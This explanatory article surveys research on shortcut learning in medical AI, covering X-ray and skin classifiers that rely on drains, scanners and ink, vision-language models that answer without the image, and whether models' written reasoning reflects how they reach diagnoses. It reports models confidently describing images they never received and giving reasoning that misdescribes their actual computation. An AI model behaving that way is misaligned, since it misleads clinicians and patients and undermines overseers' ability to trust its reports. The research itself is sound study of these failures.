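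Suppose 80 of 100 patients with a collapsed lung have already been treated with a drain. One model detects only those 80, and another detects 64 of them and 16 of the 20 without drains. Both detect 80% of the cases, but the first misses every patient who still needs treatment.

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies differed only in the random numbers used to start the last stage of training. They performed similarly on the standard test, but their AUCs varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. Two of the copies gave probabilities that were almost equally reliable on the four familiar camera types but clearly differed in reliability on the new one.

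Ten copies of a skin-disease model also varied more in accuracy within some skin types than they did overall. This evidence is weaker because chance could explain the variation for all but one skin type, and D'Amour and colleagues call the result exploratory.

Because of underspecification, an audit's result applies only to the trained copy that the auditors examined. If the developer retrains the model, even on the same data and with the same internal AUC, the new copy may rely on different patterns.

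## Which shortcuts have been found in medical data?

Researchers have found shortcuts in X-rays, skin photographs, MRI scans and health records. The best-known cases date from 2018 to 2021, and most involve models that researchers built themselves or copied from published work. The shortcuts come from equipment, treatment, patients' traits and the way hospitals order tests.

### Scanners, side markers and other traces of the equipment

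Laboratory tests were scarce in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, and many groups trained networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays. They had few X-rays of infected patients, so they often took these from one source and those of uninfected people from another. Any consistent difference between the two sources matched the diagnosis perfectly.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020) built models the same way to see what the models would learn. The X-rays of infected patients came from an online collection of 408 images, most of them cropped from figures in scientific papers, and those of uninfected patients came from the NIH. The models did very well on new images from these two sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain. The researchers then trained models on the Valencian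 X-rays, which they expected to be safer because both groups of patients came from one region and one research team had published the images. These models also did well on images from their own sources and badly on images from elsewhere.

Simpler networks had the same problem. The original models still had it when the researchers counted a Valencian patient as infected only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in the X-ray, so a difference in labels does not explain the loss.

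DeGrave and colleagues edited the X-rays to find out what the models were using. In one pair, from an infected and an uninfected patient, they swapped the markers that label the patient's left or right side. The odds of COVID-19 that the model gave rose about a millionfold for the uninfected patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected one. Hardly any of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had as large an effect. Moving an uninfected patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in infected patients' X-rays, multiplied the odds by about 700.

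The X-rays did contain real signs of the disease. The researchers trained a second network to alter X-rays of uninfected patients so that they looked like those of infected patients. It clouded the lungs, as COVID-19 does, but also changed the side markers and the edges of the picture. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

Cropping X-rays to the lungs doesn't solve this. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) did so in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* and trained a model to tell German COVID-19 patients from NIH patients with other kinds of pneumonia. Its AUC was 1.00 on new patients from the same sources but 0.38, worse than guessing, on patients from other sources. When both groups came from Valencia, the AUCs were 0.96 and 0.63. Traces of the hospital appear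 throughout an image, including in the lungs, as the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues had already suggested.

The equipment can also give away a diagnosis within one hospital system. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, collected 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, 3% of which showed a fracture. They trained models to predict 20 different things from the image, including the fracture, the patient's age and the scanner. The AUC was 0.78 for the fracture and 1.00 for the model of scanner. (*SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit for detecting shortcuts, cites this work as a case of the scanner predicting fractures perfectly, but it was the scanner that the network predicted perfectly.)

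The researchers then tested the fracture model on groups in which the patients with and without fractures resembled each other:

| How the researchers chose the patients without fractures | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Same age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar in body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar in scanner, department, urgency and other hospital details | 0.52 |

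The model did no better than chance in the last group, so nearly all of its apparent skill had come from things associated with a fracture and not from the broken bone. Part of the drop in the third row may also be due to the scanner, because matching patients on symptoms evened out the fracture rates of the two main scanners.

This model was crude, however. The researchers shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, passed it through a network trained on everyday photographs, and reduced the result to ten numbers. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of those numbers. Fine fracture lines would probably have been lost in this processing, so the study cannot show that fracture detectors in general depend on the scanner.

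Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on another group's hip fracture model from Adelaide, Australia, and its AUC stayed at 0.99 after matching. That model first located the hip joint and then analyzed it at a much higher resolution, and it was trained on about twice as many images, with a higher share of fractures. Badgeley and colleagues had fewer hospital details to match on in Adelaide, though, so they could have missed a shortcut. The model also had a weakness unrelated to any known shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report that it found 98% of fractures overall but only 90% of the subtle ones.

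More recently, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025), in *SpurBreast*, used MRI scans of patients with breast cancer to train networks to tell image slices that contain a tumour from slices that don't. They arranged the training data so that every tumour slice came from a 1.5-tesla scanner and every tumour-free slice from a 3-tesla scanner. People cannot see this difference in the images. The networks were 99% accurate on new images arranged in the same way, but only 52% and 55% on ordinary ones. Networks trained on a random selection from the same number of patients reached 77% and 81%.

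Won and colleagues made this link on purpose, so their result does not show how often scanner strength misleads a breast MRI model in practice. But the accidental link in the early COVID-19 collections was at least as strong.

### Drains, ink and rulers

The chest drain is the clearest example of a shortcut that comes from treatment. The copy of CheXNet that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined had an AUC of 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Its overall AUC was 0.87, close to the published figure for such models. An AUC of 0.77 is well above chance, so the model had learned something besides the drain.

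Newer models have the same weakness. Many build on CLIP, which trains a model to match images with text, such as X-rays with their written reports, so nobody has to label each image. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six widely used CLIP-based models, and all six were worse at detecting collapsed lungs when the patient had no chest drain. This suggests that the models rely on the drain, although patients with and without drains may differ in other ways.

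In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) examined a CLIP-based medical model, which processes an image in layers. They attached 17 small classifiers at different depths to see where a diagnosis became readable. They found patterns consistent with reliance on drains in the later layers and on scanner noise in the earlier ones. The evidence is indirect, and they say that solid conclusions will need better-annotated data.

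A shortcut in a large pretrained model matters more than one in a single classifier, because developers build many diagnostic tools on the same model. *SHORTKIT-ML* warns that these tools can all inherit the shortcut. Models that answer written questions about an image can also take cues from the wording of the question.

In skin images the best evidence concerns the violet ink that surgeons use to mark the skin. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a network that was approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed the same 130 spots, 23 melanomas and 107 harmless moles, before and after marking the skin with ink. They then cropped the photographs so that the ink was no longer visible. The published percentages work out as follows:

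| Photograph | Melanomas detected (of 23) | False alarms (of 107 moles) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

Because these were the same moles, the ink almost certainly caused the 41 extra false alarms. The researchers suspect that ink was more common in the network's training photographs of melanomas, which would make sense if doctors mark the spots that worry them. The AUC fell only a little because the ink raised the scores of both moles and melanomas. But a doctor who acts on every score above a fixed threshold would have removed or investigated many more harmless moles.

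The evidence about rulers is weaker. *CAMEO* (2026) reports that in HAM10000, a widely used collection of skin images, a measuring ruler often appears in the upper right corner, and that heat maps consistently highlight it. The method that produced these heat maps reacts strongly to any sharp edge, so the highlighting does not prove that the classifier used the ruler. *CAMEO* also describes stronger evidence from an earlier experiment by Bissoto and colleagues, who removed the skin lesion from the images and found that their classifiers remained accurate. The classifiers must have been using something in the rest of the picture, which could include rulers, ink, hair and the dark border of the frame.

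Researchers are still cataloguing these marks. For *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026), annotators manually outlined the ink marks in ISIC 2019, a large public collection. Ink can lie on the lesion itself, where cropping would not remove it.

### Age, sex and race

Researchers at Dartmouth Health, a hospital network in New Hampshire, trained models to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided refried beans or beer. Knees don't show what someone eats or drinks, but the models succeeded with accuracy that *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* calls moderate. According to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024), they relied on signs of the patient's race and sex, the city and the model of X-ray machine. Diet differs between cities and between groups of people, so anything in the image that identifies the city or the group also helps predict whether someone avoids beans or beer.

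The researchers chose a question with an absurd answer so that nobody could mistake the result for a discovery. If they had "predicted" a little-known disease, readers might have believed that the knee contained an early sign of it. The researchers also tried to remove the misleading cues, with little success. Brandon Hill, one of the researchers, says in Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* that a model prevented from learning one cue will learn another it had previously ignored. The models could even learn the year an X-ray was taken.

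Other studies found that networks can recognise traits of the patient. Badgeley and colleagues could predict age and sex from hip X-rays better than chance, and DeGrave and colleagues found that a network trained to recognise sex in chest X-rays could still recognise it in X-rays from other hospitals.

But a model that can recognise a trait does not necessarily use it for the diagnosis. Matching patients by age and sex hardly changed the AUC of the hip fracture model (0.77 to 0.76), so its accuracy depended little on those traits. Won and colleagues trained networks on tumour slices only from white patients and tumour-free slices only from Asian patients. Their accuracy on ordinary images was 71% to 72%, compared with 77% to 79% for networks trained on a random selection from a similar number of patients. Ethnicity therefore misled the networks much less than scanner strength did, even though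 each was perfectly linked to the presence of a tumour in the training data.

Age may have had a larger effect in some of the COVID-19 models. Ben Ahmed and colleagues list more than ten studies in which the patients without COVID-19 were children aged one to five, while those with COVID-19 were over 40 on average. A network could tell the two groups apart by ribcage size, and one that did would probably diagnose COVID-19 in any adult with ordinary pneumonia.

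A model can also be less accurate for one sex without using sex as a clue. Earlier studies found that models detect collapsed lungs better in one sex than in the other. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) notes that the share of patients with a chest drain also differs between men and women. The gap in detection was statistically significant with the usual mix of patients, but not when the researchers balanced the data so that drains were equally common in both sexes. They concluded that the drain shortcut causes a large part of the gap. A developer who saw only the gap might have collected more X-rays of the disadvantaged sex, which would not have helped if those X-rays had the same mix of patients with and without drains.

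Age and sex can be valid clues. Hip fractures are more common in old people, and a doctor takes this into account. But if the model's score already reflects the patient's age, the doctor may count the same evidence twice. Suppose a patient's age triples the odds of a fracture, and the model has already tripled them because it estimated the age from the bones. A doctor who thinks the score reflects only the fracture line will triple the odds again, making them three times too high.

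Badgeley and colleagues simulated a doctor who wrongly treats the image model's score and the patient's details as independent when combining them. This gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a single model that learned from both. The loss is small, but counting shared information twice could make the probabilities much too high without changing how patients are ranked, and the AUC would not reveal that error.

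### Orders and timing in health records

Health records show what doctors suspected as well as what was wrong with the patient. Badgeley and colleagues cite a study of laboratory tests and deaths by Agniel and colleagues. For 68% of the tests that were associated with death, the timing of the order predicted death better than the result did. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous order. A blood test ordered at three in the morning, two hours after the last one, suggests that someone on the ward is worried, whatever the result.

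Badgeley and colleagues found that a model could predict hip fractures without an X-ray. Given only hospital details such as the scanner, the department and the urgency of the order, it had an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for a model given only the X-ray. Adding the X-ray to the hospital details brought no improvement. Staff had evidently sorted the patients by risk before anyone took the X-ray, and the hospital details reflected their decisions.

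A sepsis predictor can exploit the same kind of information. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection at two o'clock, orders a blood culture and starts antibiotics. The predictor detects the orders and raises an alert a few minutes later. At six o'clock the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. An accuracy test would count this as a correct warning almost four hours in advance, but the alert gave the doctor no new information. It would have been useful only before two o'clock, when the predictor had no orders to use.

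Relying on doctors' orders could make a sepsis predictor look better in testing than it is on the ward. A predictor can also perform poorly for other reasons, so the Epic Sepsis Model's poor result in an outside evaluation is not enough to establish whether it relied on those orders.

### Products, patient harm and prevalence

Among these cases, the skin network is the only marketed product in which researchers demonstrated a shortcut. Hospitals widely used the Epic Sepsis Model, but its poor results could have causes other than a shortcut. The COVID-19, hip fracture, knee and breast MRI models were all built for research. But DeGrave and colleagues based their COVID-19 models closely on published designs, so their findings probably apply to those designs too.

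None of these studies measured what happened to patients whose doctors relied on the model, so they don't establish whether anyone was harmed. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues say harm is possible, for example if a regulator approved a model for detecting collapsed lungs based only on its overall result. Such harm would be hard to trace. If a model missed a collapsed lung because the patient had no chest drain, the hospital's records would show an ordinary missed diagnosis, unless someone had kept the model's output and thought to ask about drains.

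Nobody knows what share of diagnostic models use shortcuts, although there is plenty of research on them. *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, a review named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner, covers 173 papers published between 2010 and 2024. But researchers tend to study models and datasets in which they already suspect a shortcut, or plant one themselves, as in the breast MRI experiment. The number of shortcuts they find is therefore a poor guide to how common shortcuts are in the models hospitals use.

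Even a random sample of models would be hard to check. The standard method compares a model's results between groups identified in the records, such as men and women. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this misses failures linked to image properties that nobody recorded. In 2019, Badgeley and colleagues noted that the largest public X-ray collections did not include details of the scanner or hospital routine, so nobody could repeat their matching test on those collections.

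A finding about one model is also weak evidence about another. The two hip fracture models had the same task, but only one failed the matching test. Many models use a shortcut alongside real signs of disease, as the collapsed-lung model did, so anyone estimating the percentage of models that use shortcuts would first have to decide how much reliance on a shortcut counts.

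## Do models that read images and text look at the image?

A vision-language model receives a question along with the image, and the question can give away the answer. For example, "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" reveals that there is a fracture. Unlike an image classifier, the model can therefore use the wording of the question as a shortcut.

Developers usually compare such models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A benchmark leaks when its text reveals answers that were meant to come from the image. A model may do well on a leaking benchmark whether or not it uses the images.

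### Answers about images nobody sent

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, gave four commercial models six benchmarks, first with the images and then without them. The models were GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and the prompts did not mention that the images were missing. The models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average. The researchers call this ratio the mirage score:

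mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

For example, MedXpertQA-MM has 2,000 expert-level medical questions. GPT-5.1 answered 43.9% of them (877) correctly without the images and 65.5% with them. Its mirage score, the first percentage divided by the second, is 67%.

The score doesn't correct for guessing. Each of these questions has five options, so random guessing would get about 20% right. If we subtract 20 points from both accuracies, GPT-5.1 kept 52% of its above-chance accuracy without the images. Guessing inflates the score more on yes-or-no questions, like those Asadi and colleagues took from the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD. A model that was right 75% of the time with the images and guessed at random without them would score 67%.

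Asadi and colleagues write that in every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. By their own figures, Gemini 3 Pro is an exception on MedXpertQA-MM, where it scored 37.9% without the images and gained 39.9 points with them. Its mirage score there is 49%, compared with 75% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The models also described images they had not been given. The researchers wrote 200 questions about images, roughly a quarter of them in areas where a wrong answer could hurt someone, and sent them without the images. On average, the models described the missing image with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. When the prompt included a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models described missing images this way 90 to 100% of the time. GPT-5 wrote a normal report for a missing chest X-ray, and Gemini 3 Pro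 described a large stroke on a missing brain scan.

The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of missing image. It named a disease more often than it called the image normal or gave no diagnosis, and heart attacks and melanomas were among its most common answers. The prompts falsely stated that an image was attached, which makes the test harsher than simply forgetting the image. The ordinary chat versions of the models replied more often that the image was missing, unless the prompt mentioned an attachment. But a hospital's software could well state that an image is attached when the upload has failed.

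### How much the text gives away

Asadi and colleagues also trained a small language model that cannot process images. They gave it 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On questions it had not seen, it beat all the commercial models tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

The small model had an advantage in the comparison because it had been trained on 100,000 questions of the same kind. Its success shows that the text of ReXVQA contains clues to the correct answers, since the model received only text. We can't infer from this result how the other models or the radiologists reached their answers.

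*MedQA-MM* (2026) reports a similar experiment on two other sets of questions. On the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*) Image Challenge, a picture quiz for doctors, a model trained to guess from the answer options alone scored 34.5%, and a second model that also had the question text scored 56.1%. On image questions from AMBOSS, a study platform for medical students, the options-only model scored 33.0% and the model with the question text scored 87.8%. Some of the improvement from adding the text is legitimate, since a good case history often narrows the diagnosis before anyone looks at the picture, but a question that can be answered this way is a poor test of whether a model can read images.

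Removing questions whose text gives away the answer is difficult. Asadi and colleagues deleted every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left 26% of MedXpertQA-MM. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of questions (1 − 0.8³), so luck may explain many of the deletions. On what remained of a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, which is worse than guessing. This may be because the deletions left mainly questions whose text suggests a wrong answer, and the text still swayed the model when it had the image.

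### The Microsoft stress tests

Researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere put commercial models through a series of stress tests. Eric Topol (2026), a co-author, announced the study's publication in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 with the verdict that the models are "not ready". The study's first version included 175 *NEJM* questions that the researchers had picked because they need the image. GPT-5 scored as follows:

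| Version of the questions | Without the image | With the image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| Options in a different order | 32.0% | 70.9% |
| One wrong option replaced by "unknown" | 42.9% | 71.7% |
| All four wrong options replaced | 20.0% | 90.9% |

Without the image, GPT-5 answered 66 questions correctly (38%), compared with the 35 (20%) expected from guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, another OpenAI model, did about as well as GPT-5. The older GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually declined to answer, as a doctor would want.

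The researchers shuffled the options to test whether the models had learned where the right answer tends to appear. After the shuffle, GPT-5 answered ten fewer questions correctly without the image and eight more with it, and chance could explain changes of that size. The model could choose the option "unknown" when it could not determine the answer, but its accuracy rose when that option was included, probably because it ruled out "unknown" and chose among the other four.

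Replacing the wrong options was more informative. As the researchers replaced one, two, three and then all four with other plausible ones, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell steadily to 20%, no better than guessing among five options. The original wrong options must have been helping it, perhaps because the right answer stood out among them. With the image, accuracy rose to 90.9%, and the 71-point difference must have come from the image. But GPT-5 may not have needed to read the image closely if the new options were easy to rule out from it.

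In the last of these tests, the researchers replaced the image with one that matched a different option, making a formerly wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% on the original questions to 51.7%. The researchers interpreted the drop as a sign that the models had learned links between particular images and answers. That may be right, since *NEJM* quizzes are well known and may have been in the training data. The drop may also have occurred because the text still favoured the original answer.

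But the same figures show that GPT-5 used the images. A model that ignored them would give the same answer to both versions of a question and could be right on only one, so its two accuracies could add up to at most 100%. GPT-5's add up to 135%, so the image must have changed its answer on at least 35% of the questions. The sums for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 are 128% and 129%. GPT-4o's is 78%, which is possible whether or not it used the images.

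### Why removing the image is not enough

The same caution applies to the *Mirage* results. Adding the images in MedXpertQA-MM raised GPT-5.1's accuracy from 43.9% to 65.5%, which would be unlikely if the model had ignored them. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images.

Even a large drop in accuracy can mislead, because its size depends on how a model responds without the image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked models yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. When they removed the X-ray, one model, Gemma 4, declined to answer any question about whether a disease or other finding was present. When they replaced it with random noise or a photograph of a cat, the three vision-language models that normally used the X-ray said "no" whenever they answered such a question,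 so their accuracy depended on how many of the correct answers were "no".

In a better test, the researchers keep the question the same but replace the patient's X-ray with another patient's. Suppose a model correctly says that the first patient has a collapsed lung. After the swap, its answer should change if the second patient doesn't have a collapsed lung and stay the same if they do.

Lotfinia and colleagues did this with eight systems that anyone can download, using 2,548 questions in all. Two of the systems received only text, and a third analysed only the image. The results for six of them were:

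| System | Accuracy | Correct answers that changed when the new patient had the same finding status | Correct answers that changed when the new patient had the opposite status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (26B) | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL (32B) | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma 1.5 (4B) | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| MedGemma (27B), text only | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med (7B) | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
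| Mistral Small 4 (119B) | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |

LLaVA-Med received the X-rays, but every answer it gave was "yes". Mistral's answers changed about as often when they should have stayed the same as when they should have changed. Gemma, Qwen and the smaller MedGemma used the image, since their answers changed nearly twice as often or more when the finding changed as when it didn't. But when a changed finding made their correct answers wrong, they still gave the same answer about half the time.

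The difference between the last two columns measures how well the answers follow the finding. It is 100 for a perfect model, about 31 for Gemma, and 0 for a model that answers from the question alone, whatever the benchmark's mix of answers. The accuracy of a model that answers from the question alone does depend on that mix. On one block of questions, where every patient had the finding, the text-only MedGemma scored 91.8%, and a program that always said "yes" would have scored 100%.

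How much the systems used the image also varied with the finding. Those that used it changed 67 to 92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) when the finding was reversed. For atelectasis, in which part of the lung loses its air, three of the four changed only 2 to 6%. A hospital could therefore confirm that a model uses X-rays to detect pneumonia and still learn little about how it handles other diseases.

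A model can pass the swap test and still use a shortcut. Lotfinia and colleagues matched the replacement X-rays only on the finding in question, so the patients could also differ in their other diseases and attached devices. A model that recognises a collapsed lung by the chest drain would often change its answer when the replacement X-ray had no drain. The test shows that something in the image affects the answer, but not whether it is the disease or the drain.

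### Hiding the evidence

To find out which part of the image mattered, the researchers blacked out the region that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. This changed 17.5 to 33.5% of the correct answers from the three vision-language models that used the image. A black rectangle might change answers wherever it is placed, so they also hid an area of the same size elsewhere. This changed 3 to 15% of the correct answers, depending on the location. The marked region therefore had some effect of its own, though for Qwen the difference was small.

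If a model's correct answer stays the same when the marked region is hidden, that is weak evidence that the model used a shortcut. When two radiologists read 100 of the same X-rays, hiding the region changed only 38% of one's correct answers and 13% of the other's. The finding may extend beyond the marked rectangle, or the rest of the X-ray may give enough evidence. Radiologists who checked a sample of the rectangles rated fewer than half as accurately covering the main site of the finding.

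On a balanced set of 200 X-ray cases, the radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored 50 to 73%. A doctor couldn't use a model's stated probability to identify the answers that depended on the marked region. Gemma gave those answers an average probability of 97.9%, compared with 99.7% for the correct answers that didn't change.

### When the text and the image disagree

A model that can read an image may still follow the text when the two conflict. In *Multimodal foundation models exploit text to make medical image predictions*, Buckley, Diao and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 1,090 medical cases. OpenAI's o3 scored 84% on a set of cases using the images alone. When the researchers added a misleading case history, its accuracy fell to 28%.

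Doctors also weigh the history against the image, and a history that points firmly to one disease should influence the diagnosis. But Buckley and colleagues found that even mild hints of a wrong diagnosis reduced accuracy. If a doctor types "suspected pneumonia" and attaches an X-ray to get a second opinion, a model that agrees may partly be repeating the doctor's suspicion.

A model should stop giving diagnoses when an image is too poor to support one. Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, gradually blurred images or added noise, and allowed "don't know" as an answer. Only MedGemma gave enough confident, correct answers at the start to be worth following. At the point where its rate of such answers had fallen to what always giving the same answer could achieve, it still gave a diagnosis or a yes-or-no answer in 16 to 100% of cases, depending on the kind of image and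 the damage. Some of those answers may still have been based on what remained visible, because the researchers set this point for each group of images rather than for each image.

Developers can train models to decline to answer when an image is missing or wrong. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes training ten base models this way, using blank images, unrelated images, and wrong images of the right kind. The remaining failures were mostly in cases where valid and wrong images were hard to tell apart. In a hospital, those cases would include the dangerous mistake of giving the model another patient's chest X-ray.

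### Which models these results cover

*Mirage* and the stress tests mainly cover commercial models from 2024 and 2025, and neither includes the leading models of autumn 2026, which may read images better. In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* reported that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 could consistently solve many non-medical image problems, though Google's Gemini models could not. A higher score on a medical benchmark would not show that a model relies on the image, because a model that reads images better is probably also better at guessing from the text. Repeating the swap test on the new models would show whether image reading or guessing accounts for the score.

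## Does a language model's written reasoning show how it reached the diagnosis?

Anyone can read the reasoning that a language model writes out with its diagnosis, unlike the millions of numbers inside an image classifier. Many researchers treat that text as showing how the model works. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked at 35 medical AI papers from 2024 and 2025 that used written reasoning, and found that 14 relied on it as an account of what the model had computed.

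A language model's written reasoning may not show how it reached the diagnosis, because nothing guarantees that the text describes the calculation behind the answer. In the extreme case, models described findings on X-rays that nobody had sent. Barez and colleagues give a simpler example from arithmetic. Researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added two-digit numbers such as 36 and 59. It combined ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table of approximate sums. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

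Barez and colleagues call a model's reasoning faithful only if its steps affect the answer and it leaves out nothing that had a large effect. Tracing a model's internal activity is slow and hard to do on the largest models, so researchers mostly test these conditions by changing the case, the reasoning or the instructions and seeing what happens to the answer.

### Changing the case

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 language models on questions from four medical benchmarks. A program made small clinical edits to the questions by changing a patient's age or sex, turning "reports" into "does not report", or replacing "mild" with "severe". The researchers then checked whether each model's new reasoning mentioned the edit and whether its answer changed.

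One question was which drug doctors give to prevent acute mountain sickness, the headache and nausea people can get from climbing too fast. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, correctly chose acetazolamide. The program then changed "acute" to "chronic". Chronic mountain sickness is a different disease, in which people who have lived at high altitude for years make too many red blood cells. The model chose acetazolamide again, and wrote in its reasoning that mountain sickness is "also known as acute mountain sickness".

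Xu and colleagues call this outcome, in which neither the reasoning nor the answer registers the edit, chain decoupling. It occurred in 72.9% of 10,615 tests. That figure covers only the 11 models that anyone can download, because the researchers had not stored the reasoning of the three commercial ones. The full results were:

| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
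| Reasoning did not mention the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The 72.9% figure is weaker evidence of unfaithful reasoning than it appears. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. A sound reasoner would therefore usually have kept its answer, so the result depends on whether the reasoning should have mentioned the edit, and often it didn't need to. For example, if a question asks how a drug works, a good explanation would leave out the patient's age because it is irrelevant.

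Xu and colleagues describe 72.9% as conservative because their word-matching rule sometimes counted a mention where there was none. When another language model judged the reasoning by its meaning, the rate was 74.3%. This check confirms that the models rarely used the edits in their reasoning, but it doesn't establish how often they should have. Two of the models also wrote only about 21 words of reasoning, compared with a typical 160, which left little room to mention anything. Without those two, the rate was 68.5%.

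In the mountain sickness example, the model should have taken the edit into account, but its reasoning may still have been faithful. The reasoning shows that the model treated the question as one about acute mountain sickness, so a doctor who read it would have found the mistake.

The more troubling cases are the 16.6% of tests in which the answer changed but the reasoning did not mention the edit. The models always chose the most probable next word, so repeating the unedited question would have produced the same answer, and the edit almost certainly caused the change. Some of these cases may be harmless. If a patient no longer reports a fever, a model might stop listing fever as a reason, and the word-matching rule would not count that as a mention. Others could be dangerous. The clinicians also reviewed 75 changed answers and agreed that 10 were harmful. In one, a model no longer treated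 a patient with signs of sepsis as urgent after the program had changed the patient's age or sex.

A better test would use edits that change the correct diagnosis, so that keeping the old answer would be wrong. The benchmark MamaBench has 217 pairs of related cases in maternal and child health whose details point to different diagnoses. In Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues (2026), *MamaReason*, the better of two versions of a specially trained model diagnosed both cases correctly in 138 pairs (64%). A model that ignored the differing details would give both patients the same diagnosis and get no pair right. The result shows that the model's answers often depended on those details, but not that its written reasoning reported what it had used.

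### Changing the reasoning

Xu and colleagues also edited the reasoning without changing the question. They cut off the second half, deleted a step, changed a number, swapped two steps or inserted an irrelevant sentence, then had the model continue from the edited text to an answer. The median change in accuracy across the 14 models was about zero, and for 11 of them the change was within 1.6 percentage points of zero. Nine of the downloadable models also took the tests without writing any reasoning, and typically did about as well.

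The researchers therefore call the reasoning "decorative", meaning that it does not cause the answer. They say this is a weaker claim than calling it unfaithful, because text that does not cause an answer could still correctly describe how the model reached it.

Even the weaker claim goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The prompt still contained the question, and the models continued writing from the edited text, so they could restore what the researchers had removed. Many exam questions also need little reasoning, and a model that has memorised which drug prevents mountain sickness can answer with or without the steps. Barez and colleagues describe the same effect in arithmetic, where a model that had written "144 = 12 × 12" still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after researchers deleted that step. A model may have several ways to reach an answer, so it can use another if an edit blocks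 one.

Barez and colleagues also discuss the opposing view that a model needs its written steps on hard problems, much as a person needs paper for long division. The MamaBench results give this some support. The same model diagnosed both cases correctly in 116 pairs when it answered directly, and in 138 when it reasoned first. The 138 includes answers it gave only after a follow-up prompt, because it often ran out of space before finishing. Written reasoning may therefore matter more in difficult cases than Xu and colleagues' results on exam questions suggest.

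In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 exam questions. They blanked out the content of one reasoning step at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps.

Removing steps lowered average accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points, so their claim that it improved answers more often than it harmed them is misleading. They compared the share of wrong answers that a removal corrected with the share of right answers that it spoiled. Each model had only 8 to 14 wrong answers and at least 86 right ones, so removals could correct a larger share than they spoiled and still lower accuracy.

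Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, point out that no test that removes a single step from the written reasoning can tell a step the model never needed from one whose content appears elsewhere in the text.

### Removing the findings a model cites

A doctor reading a rationale mostly wants to know whether the findings it lists were the ones that mattered. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested this with six models and 150 exam questions. Each model answered a question and named the clinical concepts behind its answer, usually five. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. They define the causal faithfulness score as

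CFS(q, m) = |{c ∈ C : A(q \ c) ≠ A(q)}| / |C|

Here C is the set of concepts that model m cited for question q, A(q) is its original answer, and A(q \ c) is its answer after concept c is removed from the question. The score is the share of cited concepts whose removal changes the answer.

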